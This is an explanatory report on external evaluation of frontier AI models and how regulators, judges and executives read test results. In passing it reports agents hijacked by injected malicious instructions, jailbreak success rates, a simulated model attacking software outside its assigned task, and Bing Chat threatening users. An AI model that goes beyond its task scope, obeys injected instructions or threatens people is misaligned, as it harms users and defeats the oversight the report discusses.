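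METR disclosed that OpenAI could block some of the conclusions in METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. An adviser needs to know such terms because, without that disclosure, a regulator might have cited the report as formal oversight.

### Why developers restrict access

Developers see benefits in outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says such testing protects against blind spots and helps validate safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum also sees it as a source of independent methods and extra expertise, but only "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to developers.

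Their main argument for restrictions is security. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven risks of letting outsiders in:

- Somebody steals the model.
- Somebody learns enough to reconstruct its capabilities.
- Somebody tampers with it.
- Somebody finds a way past its safeguards.
- An evaluator exposes sensitive information by accident.
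- An attacker obtains an evaluator's login.
- Access continues after the evaluation has ended.

These risks are serious. An evaluator with a full copy of Tern's weights would become a target for the same thieves the test is meant to study. But the risks do not justify every restriction. An evaluator who only sends prompts to Tern cannot copy the weights in the normal course of the work, and publishing a success rate is much less risky than publishing the prompts that worked.

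Hurel and colleagues match six types of evaluator access to the risks each creates. They recommend ordinary security measures, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It had support from Google, which as a developer has an interest in how much access becomes standard. Its approach still gives evaluators a way to challenge a refusal of access, because the developer would have to name the risk and explain why a narrower control would not be enough.

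Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control.

### Proposals to make findings count

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes to stop developers from choosing and paying their own assessors. Each leading company would instead pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the spending levels of the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

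Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. Paying assessors from a pooled fund would remove the incentive to overlook problems, but it would not give them access to a model. A company could contribute to the fund and still allow only four days of testing, so the fund would also need standard access terms.

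Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and disclosure of financial ties. Companies could correct factual errors in an audit report but not influence its conclusions. Boards, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report even if the public version was redacted. The paper also defines four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible, so an executive who hears that a developer "passed an audit" should ask how much the auditor had to take on trust.

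Leicht proposes separating testing from advocacy. Evaluation companies would become ordinary businesses, while governments and civil society groups with no stake in the industry would decide which tests to buy. This would weaken the incentive to find something alarming, as long as developers did not become the main customers.

None of these changes would require a developer to act on an evaluator's findings. Casper and colleagues recommend formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. In Tern's case, a duty to respond might give the developer 60 days to repair the fault, publish a plan or explain why it disagrees. The burden would be modest at first, since 179 significant findings in three and a half years is about four a month for the whole industry. It could grow if the duty encouraged people to submit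 weak findings, so someone would have to screen submissions.

The evaluator would then repeat the test. If Tern's break-ins fell from 30 in 50 to none in 50, the repair would clearly have helped, although the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The evaluator would also need to try new methods, because the developer might have blocked only the prompts in the first report.

Badly designed rules could make matters worse. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the American digital rights group CDT, warns that outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people, and cites New York City's narrow audit law for hiring tools. A duty to respond would have the same weakness if any reply satisfied it.

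### American tests of Chinese models

Governments have interests of their own, even though a government institute does not need a developer's money and can test models with public weights without the developer's permission. In September 2025 CAISI, the American centre since renamed CAISSI, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, with a statement by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

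Some of the results support a warning about security. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. NIST's announcement doesn't give the rates behind this ratio, which matter because 12% against 1% would justify less concern than 60% against 5%. In response, a company could reasonably choose another model, or add protections and test its own agent.

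Lutnick's conclusion goes much further than these results. CAISI tested models from one Chinese company, so its results cannot show that French or Canadian models are dangerous. Lower scores on programming and hacking tests also don't make a model dangerous to rely on. In his AI Action Plan, the president had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and assess the capabilities of "adversary AI systems", so the political framing came before the results. CAISI is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the American government.

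The measurements and the framing then reached the public together. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) introduced the evaluation as one that called Chinese models "adversary AI". A reader who distrusts that label may also reject the jailbreaking result, which could be correct regardless of the secretary's views on China.

CAISI's later evaluations were plainer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, contains no statement by a politician. It describes the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics, but the scores are more mixed. Kimi matched the DeepSeek model on one hacking test and beat it by about 14 percentage points on the other, and it outscored every American model in the comparison on one mathematics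 test. Its answers also agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so the risk of biased answers depends partly on the customer's language.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) addresses some of the doubts about fairness. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI placed it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly, and kept some test questions private. It found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that a government promoting American AI would be unlikely to invent.

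An evaluator who commits to the benchmarks in advance still has to decide which abilities should count. CAISI combined the scores in a statistical model that gives equal weight to five subjects. On its scale, a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5's odds are about 3^(460/200), or 12.5, times as high as V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

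The gap varies greatly by subject. V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but it scored 32% on the hacking test against GPT-5.5's 71%. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from only some of the tasks. A company that wants a model for mathematics could treat the two as nearly equal and compare prices. An official assessing the threat from hackers should use the hacking result instead of the eight-month average, and ask CAISI to run the remaining tasks.

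## How officials, judges and executives read technical results

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro puts the model eight months behind on average, but the results vary widely by subject. An official's conclusion depends on which of these figures they notice and how they interpret them. A search found no experiments that tested what officials, lawyers or executives conclude from AI evaluation results. The closest evidence comes from interviews with people who use evaluations, and from experiments on climate reports, forensic evidence and emails to legislators.

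### What people who use evaluations report

For *More than Marketing* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they use benchmarks. Three worked in policy, eight in research, and eight on products, including a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist.

Researchers and people working in policy and product development all used scores to compare models. For the researchers, beating the previous model was often enough. The others also had to decide whether a model was good enough for a particular purpose, and they rarely thought a benchmark could settle that. One engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is little help in judging whether that person is healthier than somebody else.

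A low score was more likely to stop a model than a high score was to get it approved. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project, but a software developer had never seen anybody launch or cancel a product because of a benchmark.

Treating low scores as decisive makes sense for product quality, because a model that fails easy questions will probably fail customers' harder ones. The same habit is risky in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. If Tern, the hypothetical hacking model, had copied records from only 2 of the 50 dental practices, an executive might conclude that it was harmless without asking how hard the evaluators had tried to make it succeed.

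In early 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society. The experts said that evaluations did not always change company practice or release decisions. Among the field's problems, the institute listed that results are hard to interpret and act on. It thought evaluations were most useful to governments for exploring risks and setting priorities, less ready for investigating a particular company, and least ready to serve as a condition of release. The interviews took place before the current EU and state rules, and OpenAI has since cancelled a release because of test results.

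Neither study checked whether people understood the results they used. Interviewees may remember their decisions as more careful than they were. Hardy and colleagues recruited partly through social media and personal recommendations, which probably attracted people with strong opinions about benchmarks. The three policy staff interviewed cannot represent officials in general.

### How readers interpret words for probability

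Experiments can measure misunderstanding directly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study that tested whether the public reads these words as the panel intends. The study collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages.

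Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. One saw the original wording along with the panel's table of definitions. The other saw the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The last two columns below give the share of estimates that fell within the panel's range.

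| Term | Panel's meaning | Definitions in a separate table | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

On average, putting the numbers in the sentence raised the share of answers within the panel's range from 27% to 40%. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* gives the same figures. In every sample, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended.

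The panel's definitions cause part of the trouble because they differ from ordinary usage. Budescu describes a follow-up in which researchers redefined the four terms to match what American participants meant by them in daily life. Australian and British readers' estimates fell within the new ranges about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the official ranges. He recommends changing the definitions and always printing the numbers.

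Word choice can also affect which reasons readers think of. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* explains that people asked to complete "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because…" give reasons why a flood would not happen, but give reasons why it would if the sentence begins "There is a chance of flood". An adviser who writes that an attack is "unlikely" may lead a board to think mainly about why it would not happen, even if the adviser meant a 30% chance.

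These findings probably apply to the risk labels in AI reports. A definition of "very low risk" in an appendix may be little help to somebody who reads only the summary. But the study's participants were members of the public, and officials who see such terms every week may interpret them better. AI reports also raise a problem that the climate study did not have to deal with, because the climate panel was stating probabilities of events in the world, whereas most AI test scores are success rates in a test. A reader could easily take Tern's 60% to mean "a 60% chance of theft", and printing the number more prominently would make that mistake more likely.

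### How mock jurors read forensic statistics

Forensic experts similarly have to translate a match between two samples into evidence about a defendant. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, gave 541 American adults, recruited online, a written account of a sexual assault case. When first asked to assume that the forensic test had been inconclusive, only 3.6% voted guilty. They then learned that the defendant's DNA or shoe was consistent with traces at the scene.

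The researchers randomly varied the strength of the match and the way the expert described it. In the stronger version, the expert said one of three things:

- One person in a million would match by chance.
- The result was a million times more likely if the trace came from the defendant than if it came from a random person.
- The evidence gave "very strong support" to the claim that the trace came from the defendant.

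In the weaker version, "a hundred" replaced "a million" and "moderate" replaced "very strong". All three descriptions were meant to convey the same strength of evidence.

When the expert gave the chance of a random match, the odds of a guilty verdict were about four times as high with the stronger evidence as with the weaker. With the other two descriptions, the strength of the evidence made no significant difference to verdicts. According to the paper's abstract, this problem occurred only with shoeprints, and verdicts were sensitive to the strength of DNA evidence in every format. But the analysis of verdicts found no significant difference between DNA and shoeprints in this respect, so it is safer to conclude that format matters than to say exactly when.

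Participants also gave the evidence much less weight than the expert's number alone would imply. A one-in-a-million match should multiply the odds that the defendant left the trace by a million. On a scale where each step was roughly a tenfold change in the odds of guilt, those who saw the stronger evidence moved up only about two steps on average, or a factor of about a hundred.

This caution was partly reasonable. The expert admitted that the number covered only coincidental matches, not laboratory errors or planted evidence. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 cases, the total chance of a false match is about 1 in 1,000, however rare the DNA profile is. When Thompson and Newman accounted for participants' own estimates of such errors, they found that participants gave DNA about the right weight but still gave shoeprints too little.

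Confidence intervals in AI evaluations account only for random error, so a brief should name the largest source of error, even if nobody can put a number on it.

Many participants also accepted false interpretations of the testimony. A common mistake is to read "one person in 100 would match" as "there is a 1% chance that somebody else left the trace". But in a city of a million people, about 10,000 would match. Someone making the same mistake about a tool that detects AI break-ins would take a 5% false alarm rate to mean 95% certainty about each flagged case, when the true figure in the earlier example was 45%.

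Real jurors may do better than people paid 70 cents to read a case alone. *Statistics in the Jury Box*, an experiment with members of a jury pool, found that some jurors fell for statistical fallacies, but that the group was not overwhelmed by an expert's claim that a DNA match excluded more than 99.98% of Caucasians.

Judges make mistakes too. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios*, point to many rulings in which judges misunderstood likelihood ratios, the "million times more likely" format above. Their best-known example is *R v T*, a 2010 decision of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. They reviewed 17 papers and concluded that the research does not yet show which way of presenting the ratios is easiest to understand. An AI expert preparing testimony therefore has no proven format to rely on, and would be sensible to show the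 wording to a few people without technical training and ask them what they think it means.

### What gets a legislator's attention

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what makes officials look at policy information in the first place. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. They randomly varied whether an email contained expert information, a story or only background on the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The emails also varied in whether they emphasised economic competition or ethics.

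The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on further material, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the background email, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices had responded to the background email, about 13% would have responded to either of the others. Stories and expert information were about equally effective, as were the economic and ethical emphases.

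The experiment measured attention through clicks, which do not show whether legislators learned anything. Schiff and Schiff (2024) write in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that stories "appear to help legislators get up to speed quickly", but a legislator could open the story about Williams and come away with a poor idea of how often facial recognition fails.

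This suggests that a concrete case will not put legislators off and may be as good an opening as a statistic. It may matter whose story it is. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* reports experiments in which legislators clicked more often on a fact sheet about substance use when the sender described their own experience or motives. Stories about somebody else did not help and sometimes reduced engagement. By analogy, an evaluator might do better to describe watching a model break out of a test than to retell a stranger's misfortune, though nobody seems to have tested this with AI.

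The 2021 results, which were similar for both parties, may also be out of date. Schiff has since surveyed 129 state legislators, in *How new issues become polarized*, to study whether AI is becoming a partisan issue. If it is, the same story could appeal to one party and put off the other.

### Practical advice and the rules for intelligence reports

Wei advises testing what officials can act on, tying each number to a model of the risk, and putting a summary first. This advice comes from experience rather than experiments. The interviews support tying numbers to risk, because people in policy wanted to know what an AI model could do in absolute terms and found that benchmarks mostly ranked it against other models.

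He also warns that a series of small increases can hide a large one. Suppose Tern's success rate rises by eight percentage points with each of five releases, from 20% to 60%. Every brief could truthfully call the change modest, and no official would learn that the rate had tripled. Comparing each release with both the previous version and a fixed starting point avoids this.

American intelligence agencies have worked on the same problem for decades. According to Marchio, in *If the Weatherman Can*, a director of the Defense Intelligence Agency asked in the 1970s why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. The current rules are in a directive known as ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees the agencies. Analysts must choose from seven bands of likelihood:

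| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with an 85% probability "very likely", but the climate panel would call it only "likely". Readers of both kinds of report need the numbers to notice the difference.

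ICD 203 also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how far the analyst trusts the basis for that judgement. Analysts must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. According to a 2019 paper from NIU, the agencies' own university, senior readers had complained that such sentences confused them, and the 2015 rule did not end the confusion, partly because analysts themselves disagreed about what confidence levels meant. In the paper's example, an analyst writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then admits to low confidence. Even in separate sentences, the two statements make no sense together, because an analyst with poor evidence has no grounds for near certainty.

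Other parts of the directive suit AI evaluations. Analysts must put the main message first, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgements, and say what new information would change their minds. They must also not let policy preferences influence their judgement. That last requirement is in tension with Wei's advice to choose tests that will prompt action and to suggest policies. An adviser can follow both by writing a finding that would stay the same whatever they recommended.

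### One result written twice

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples is deciding whether to let an agent built on GPT-6 Astra maintain its software. Its adviser has read about the AISI simulation in which Astra attacked software outside the scope of its test. A poor brief might read:

> GPT-6 Astra is significantly more prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (29.2% vs 6.3%). We assess with moderate confidence that misconduct in deployment is unlikely, but we cannot rule it out. The bank should exercise caution.

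A better one might read:

> We recommend testing an Astra agent for two weeks on a copy of our systems, with its filters on, before letting it change our live software. In a British government simulation with Astra's cyber filters off, the model attacked software outside its task in about 29 of every 100 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 6 of every 100. We would use Astra with its filters on, and this test does not show how often that version would attack. We think it is likely (55–80%) that the filters would stop most such attacks, but we have low confidence in this estimate because we have seen no test of the filtered version on work like ours. If the agent attacks anything outside its task during our test, we will recommend against using it.

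The second version opens with a decision the bank can make, as both Wei and ICD 203 recommend. "Exercise caution" would fit almost anything the bank did next.

The main number now appears in the same sentence as the facts that this was a simulation and that the filters were off. Ministers left out similar conditions when they passed on AISI's hacking results, and people who copy a figure are less likely to drop a condition in the same sentence. Worried and sceptical readers also tend to draw opposite lessons from the same behaviour test, and including the conditions helps because both can see what the evaluators did.

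"Attacked software outside its task" replaces "unsanctioned supply-chain attacks", which few board members would understand. "Significantly" was cut because many readers take it to mean "a lot", whereas statisticians use it to mean that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The rates are rounded because 29.2% suggests more precision than the test had. The adviser could add the estimated interval of 17% to 44%, but the recommendation would be the same at either end, and the fact that the filters weren't tested matters more.

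The adviser now puts a number beside the likelihood and states the confidence level, with a reason, in a separate sentence. The adviser has also dropped "cannot rule it out", which gives the board no idea how large the risk is, and added what the filters would probably do, so a reader is less likely to think only of reasons why nothing will go wrong.

The 55–80% is the adviser's own judgement, so it is in a separate paragraph from AISI's results. Even specialists can make poor estimates of this kind. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features were and were off by 20 percentage points on average. An adviser with no real basis for a range should leave it out and ask for the two-week test.

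An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether readers would understand the second version better. Researchers could randomly assign about 200 officials and executives to read one of the two versions, then ask them whether AISI had tested the product the bank would use. With 100 people in each group, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 40% to 60%.

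## How much evidence a government should need before it acts

The bank in the last example can settle many of its doubts with a two-week test on a copy of its own systems, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model rarely has such a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

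A government that waits for better evidence may not get it in time. The best models improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years, and developers keep much of what they know private. Tests before release also often fail to predict what happens afterwards. In one study, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed, so an official who relied on those scores would have missed the problem.

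### The case for a high standard

The dispute grew out of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that a major law based on a poor understanding of the risk could do more harm than good. For example, a licensing scheme aimed at the wrong danger would cost companies money and occupy inspectors while the real danger grew.

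They also want researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology such as search engines. If thieves can already copy patient records with free software, restricting Tern, the hypothetical hacking model, would prevent few thefts.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed steps for governments to take in the meantime. They favoured more transparency from developers, suggested that a registry of capable models might help, and called for an early warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of harm after release. They also proposed a "blueprint" that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate responses. Officials could then agree in advance on what to do if a model breaks into a well-defended hospital's computer network, even if they disagree about whether that will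 ever happen.

How demanding this standard is depends on what counts as evidence. If only observed harm counts, a government could not use simulations to justify a rule and would have to wait until somebody had been hurt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, also accepts careful, systematic analysis as evidence about AI. It notes that medicine can insist on randomised trials because its scientific foundations are stronger.

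Transformer observed in 2024 that many people calling for "evidence-based" policy doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that the subtext was to leave such risks alone until more was known. This describes some users of the phrase better than Bommasani and colleagues, who listed extreme risks among those that researchers should study. But they did not define "highly committal" or "high", so an official who opposes a rule can always claim that the evidence for it falls short.

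### The case against waiting for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence but argue that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study or that companies prefer not to discuss. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could not learn from it.

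A new kind of disaster also has no record before it first happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those nine flights were very little evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the formula used earlier for hacking tests with zero successes.

Casper and colleagues also point to tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies publicised scientific doubt to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret his part in this: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They add that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 statement, including a vice-president at Meta and several company founders, had industry ties it did not list. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them.

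Readers should have been told about those ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because by 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking killed people, whereas much of the AI dispute concerns harms that nobody has yet observed. The history shows that a company may call for more research in bad faith, so an official should ask what result would change the company's mind.

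*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information on AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone by supplying most of the technical information. The data do not cover private meetings, and counting citations does not measure the quality of the cited research.

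### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a labelling rule sooner, because the labels supply some of the missing knowledge.

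They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the 15 and the United States met one. California has since passed SB 53, which takes much the same approach.

Developers may object to the burden, or fear that the information will lead to stricter rules and lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. They add that evidence-based policy is working as it should if the information later persuades legislators to go further. Their reply about the burden is weaker for a small company that falls under the rules because of a badly chosen threshold, though they consider some unnecessary paperwork a minor harm compared with the risks.

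The two groups disagree less on this point than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency and reports of harm, and Casper's group mainly complains that Bommasani's group did not specify what regulators should require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points AI researchers agree on, likewise asks policymakers to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

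Reporting rules can protect people only if someone uses the reports. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* found a documented government response to only a minority of adverse findings. A government that adopts reporting rules still has to decide which findings would make it act.

### Should developers have to prove safety?

The critics who accuse evaluators of relieving companies of the burden of proof reject the assumption, shared by both groups, that developers may continue while others gather evidence. They point out that leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but disagree about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to prevent it. The critics see this disagreement as itself a reason to stop. They think a company that wants to continue should have to prove that its research will not kill everyone, rather than the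 public having to prove that a particular model is dangerous.

The limits of testing support part of this argument. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a sequel to *Declare and Justify*, concludes that evaluations are valuable but should not be the main way to ensure safety, partly because they cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. Tests can therefore miss abilities, and this gap favours the company if the law lets it continue unless a test finds danger, but counts against it if it has to prove safety.

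Since 1962, American law has required drug manufacturers to show that a drug is both safe and effective before they sell it. But a drug company can run a clinical trial that regulators accept as proof, whereas no AI developer has an equivalent test for loss of control. Until somebody invents one, requiring AI developers to prove safety would in practice ban the most advanced models. Some critics want that, but they then have to defend a ban and its drawbacks.

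The critics also argued that evaluations were pointless because no law forbade releasing a dangerous model. This objection is somewhat weaker now that the EU and several American states have introduced testing and reporting requirements, though few of these laws would block a release because of an evaluation score.

Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, argues for using imperfect tests. He is head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, so he has a professional interest in evaluation. He accepts that scores are hard to interpret, that models may have seen the answers and that comparisons with people are often unfair. But he argues that policymakers who ignore the tests will still make decisions, based on impressions or a habit of leaving industry to regulate itself.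 He thinks even a bad evaluation gives some information, especially to readers who understand what it measured.

A bad test can do harm if an official treats it as proof of safety. Manheim says a useful evaluation needs information about what the evaluators did, context that explains what the result implies, and some action that depends on the result. The action matters because information that changes nobody's behaviour has, in a formal sense, no value.

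His argument is compatible with requiring developers to prove safety, because a regulator could do that and still need tests to check their claims. He shows that governments should measure, but he doesn't show who should bear the risk when the measurements are inconclusive.

### A break-even probability

A simple rule makes the disagreement more precise. A government should act if

probability of harm × loss × share of the loss averted > cost of acting

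The rule resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence, except that the government is choosing the precaution. Suppose, for illustration, that a model might enable a cyberattack that causes $10 billion of damage, and that restricting access to the model would cost $50 million and avert 30% of the damage, or $3 billion. The break-even probability of the attack is then $50 million divided by $3 billion, or about 1.7%.

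Suppose the available tests put the probability between 0.5% and 5%. At 0.5%, the restriction would avert an expected $15 million of damage, $35 million less than it costs. At 5%, it would avert $150 million, a net gain of $100 million. Because the tests don't establish whether the restriction is worth its cost, two officials could read the same report correctly and reach opposite decisions.

Changing the loss or the cost moves the break-even point much further than most tests could move the probability.

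| Possible loss | Government action | Cost | Share averted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Restrict access | $50 million | 30% | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | Delay the release for a year | $500 million | 30% | 17% |
| $10 trillion | Restrict access | $50 million | 30% | 0.0017% |
| $10 trillion | Halt development | $1 trillion | 100% | 10% |

The delay in the second row is the kind of costly measure for which Bommasani and colleagues demand strong evidence. Its break-even probability is 17%, far above any probability the tests suggest. A government could reasonably reject the delay and still consider restricting access on the same evidence.

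The third row shows why people who fear an enormous loss are hard to reassure with tests. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.0017%, an evaluator would need about 180,000 independent, realistic trials without a failure. But a halt is much more expensive than a restriction. With the figures in the last row, a halt is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 10%. Its supporters must therefore believe either that the risk is that high or that the loss would be even larger than the row assumes, as many would say of extinction.

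### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that officials decide once, with the evidence they already have. Suppose they think 0.5% and 5% are equally likely. The average is 2.75%, so restricting access now would have an expected net gain of $32.5 million. If they could first run a test that showed which figure was right, they would restrict access only in the 5% case. They would gain $100 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $50 million on average. The test is therefore worth up to $17.5 million, even though it averts no damage itself.

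This is the strongest argument for rules that generate evidence, but it assumes that no attack happens during the wait. If more than about 23% of the expected damage would occur before the test result, the officials would do better to restrict access immediately, even if the test were free. They could also restrict access now and lift the restriction if the test gave 0.5%. That works only if the restriction is easy to repeal, and many rules are hard to repeal, which is part of the reason the evidence dilemma arises.

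The rule also treats every dollar alike, whoever loses it. A developer pays much of the cost of a restriction, while patients, hospitals and other third parties suffer most of the harm from an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure, because the developer has too little reason to prevent harm to others. An official may reasonably accept $60 million of costs to a profitable company to spare the public $50 million of expected harm, even though this would fail the rule.

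Irreversible harm is even harder to include. A company can recover from an unnecessary six-month delay, but nobody can undo deaths or recall a model whose weights thousands of people have copied. A government might therefore act on less evidence than the break-even point requires when the harm it is trying to prevent would be permanent. It should apply the same caution to its own measures, since a ban could also do lasting damage if it drove researchers abroad or delayed a medical treatment.

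Some people doubt that officials can estimate the probability at all. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. This objection is strong for extinction but weaker for cyberattacks, which have a long record. Officials who reject the estimates still have to decide whether to act, and if they don't act, that implies they think either the probability is below the break-even point or the rule is wrong.

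### Whether evaluators should recommend actions

An evaluator who finds that Tern broke into 30 of 50 simulated networks could report only that result or also advise against releasing the model. Leicht wants results to lead to explicit recommendations, in classes ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". He also wants evaluators to state whether each finding concerns the current model or the direction of progress. Tern's result might justify restricting access today, while a small improvement in a weak model might justify only preparing for its successors.

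He worries about what happens when alarming results have no consequences. If the results show serious danger now, evaluators should publicly demand that the company stop. If they only show where the technology is heading, dramatic publicity is misleading and gives people reason to discount a later warning that is urgent. His example is OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI released even though evaluators had expressed concern. If nothing terrible followed, opponents of regulation could say that the evaluators had raised a false alarm. A clear recommendation would let outsiders check who had warned of what.

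Leicht wrote this before the current EU and state laws, and before OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, so inaction is less common now than it was then. His claim that the public pays less attention after warnings are ignored is plausible, but he supports it with argument rather than an experiment.

One reason to separate measurement from recommendations is that a policy decision depends on more than an evaluator measures. Tern's test gives some information about the probability of harm, but none about the cost of a restriction, how much of that cost hospitals and customers would bear, or how much risk the public should accept. An evaluator who recommends a ban has to make these judgements without help from the test, and has no special authority to make them.

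Recommendations can also damage trust in the measurements. Leicht himself notes that some funders support both evaluators and the groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations. He thinks SB 1047 lost support because Dan Hendrycks was involved in both drafting the bill and the testing company Gray Swan, a conflict of interest that Hendrycks eventually resolved. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may instead hesitate to recommend a delay.

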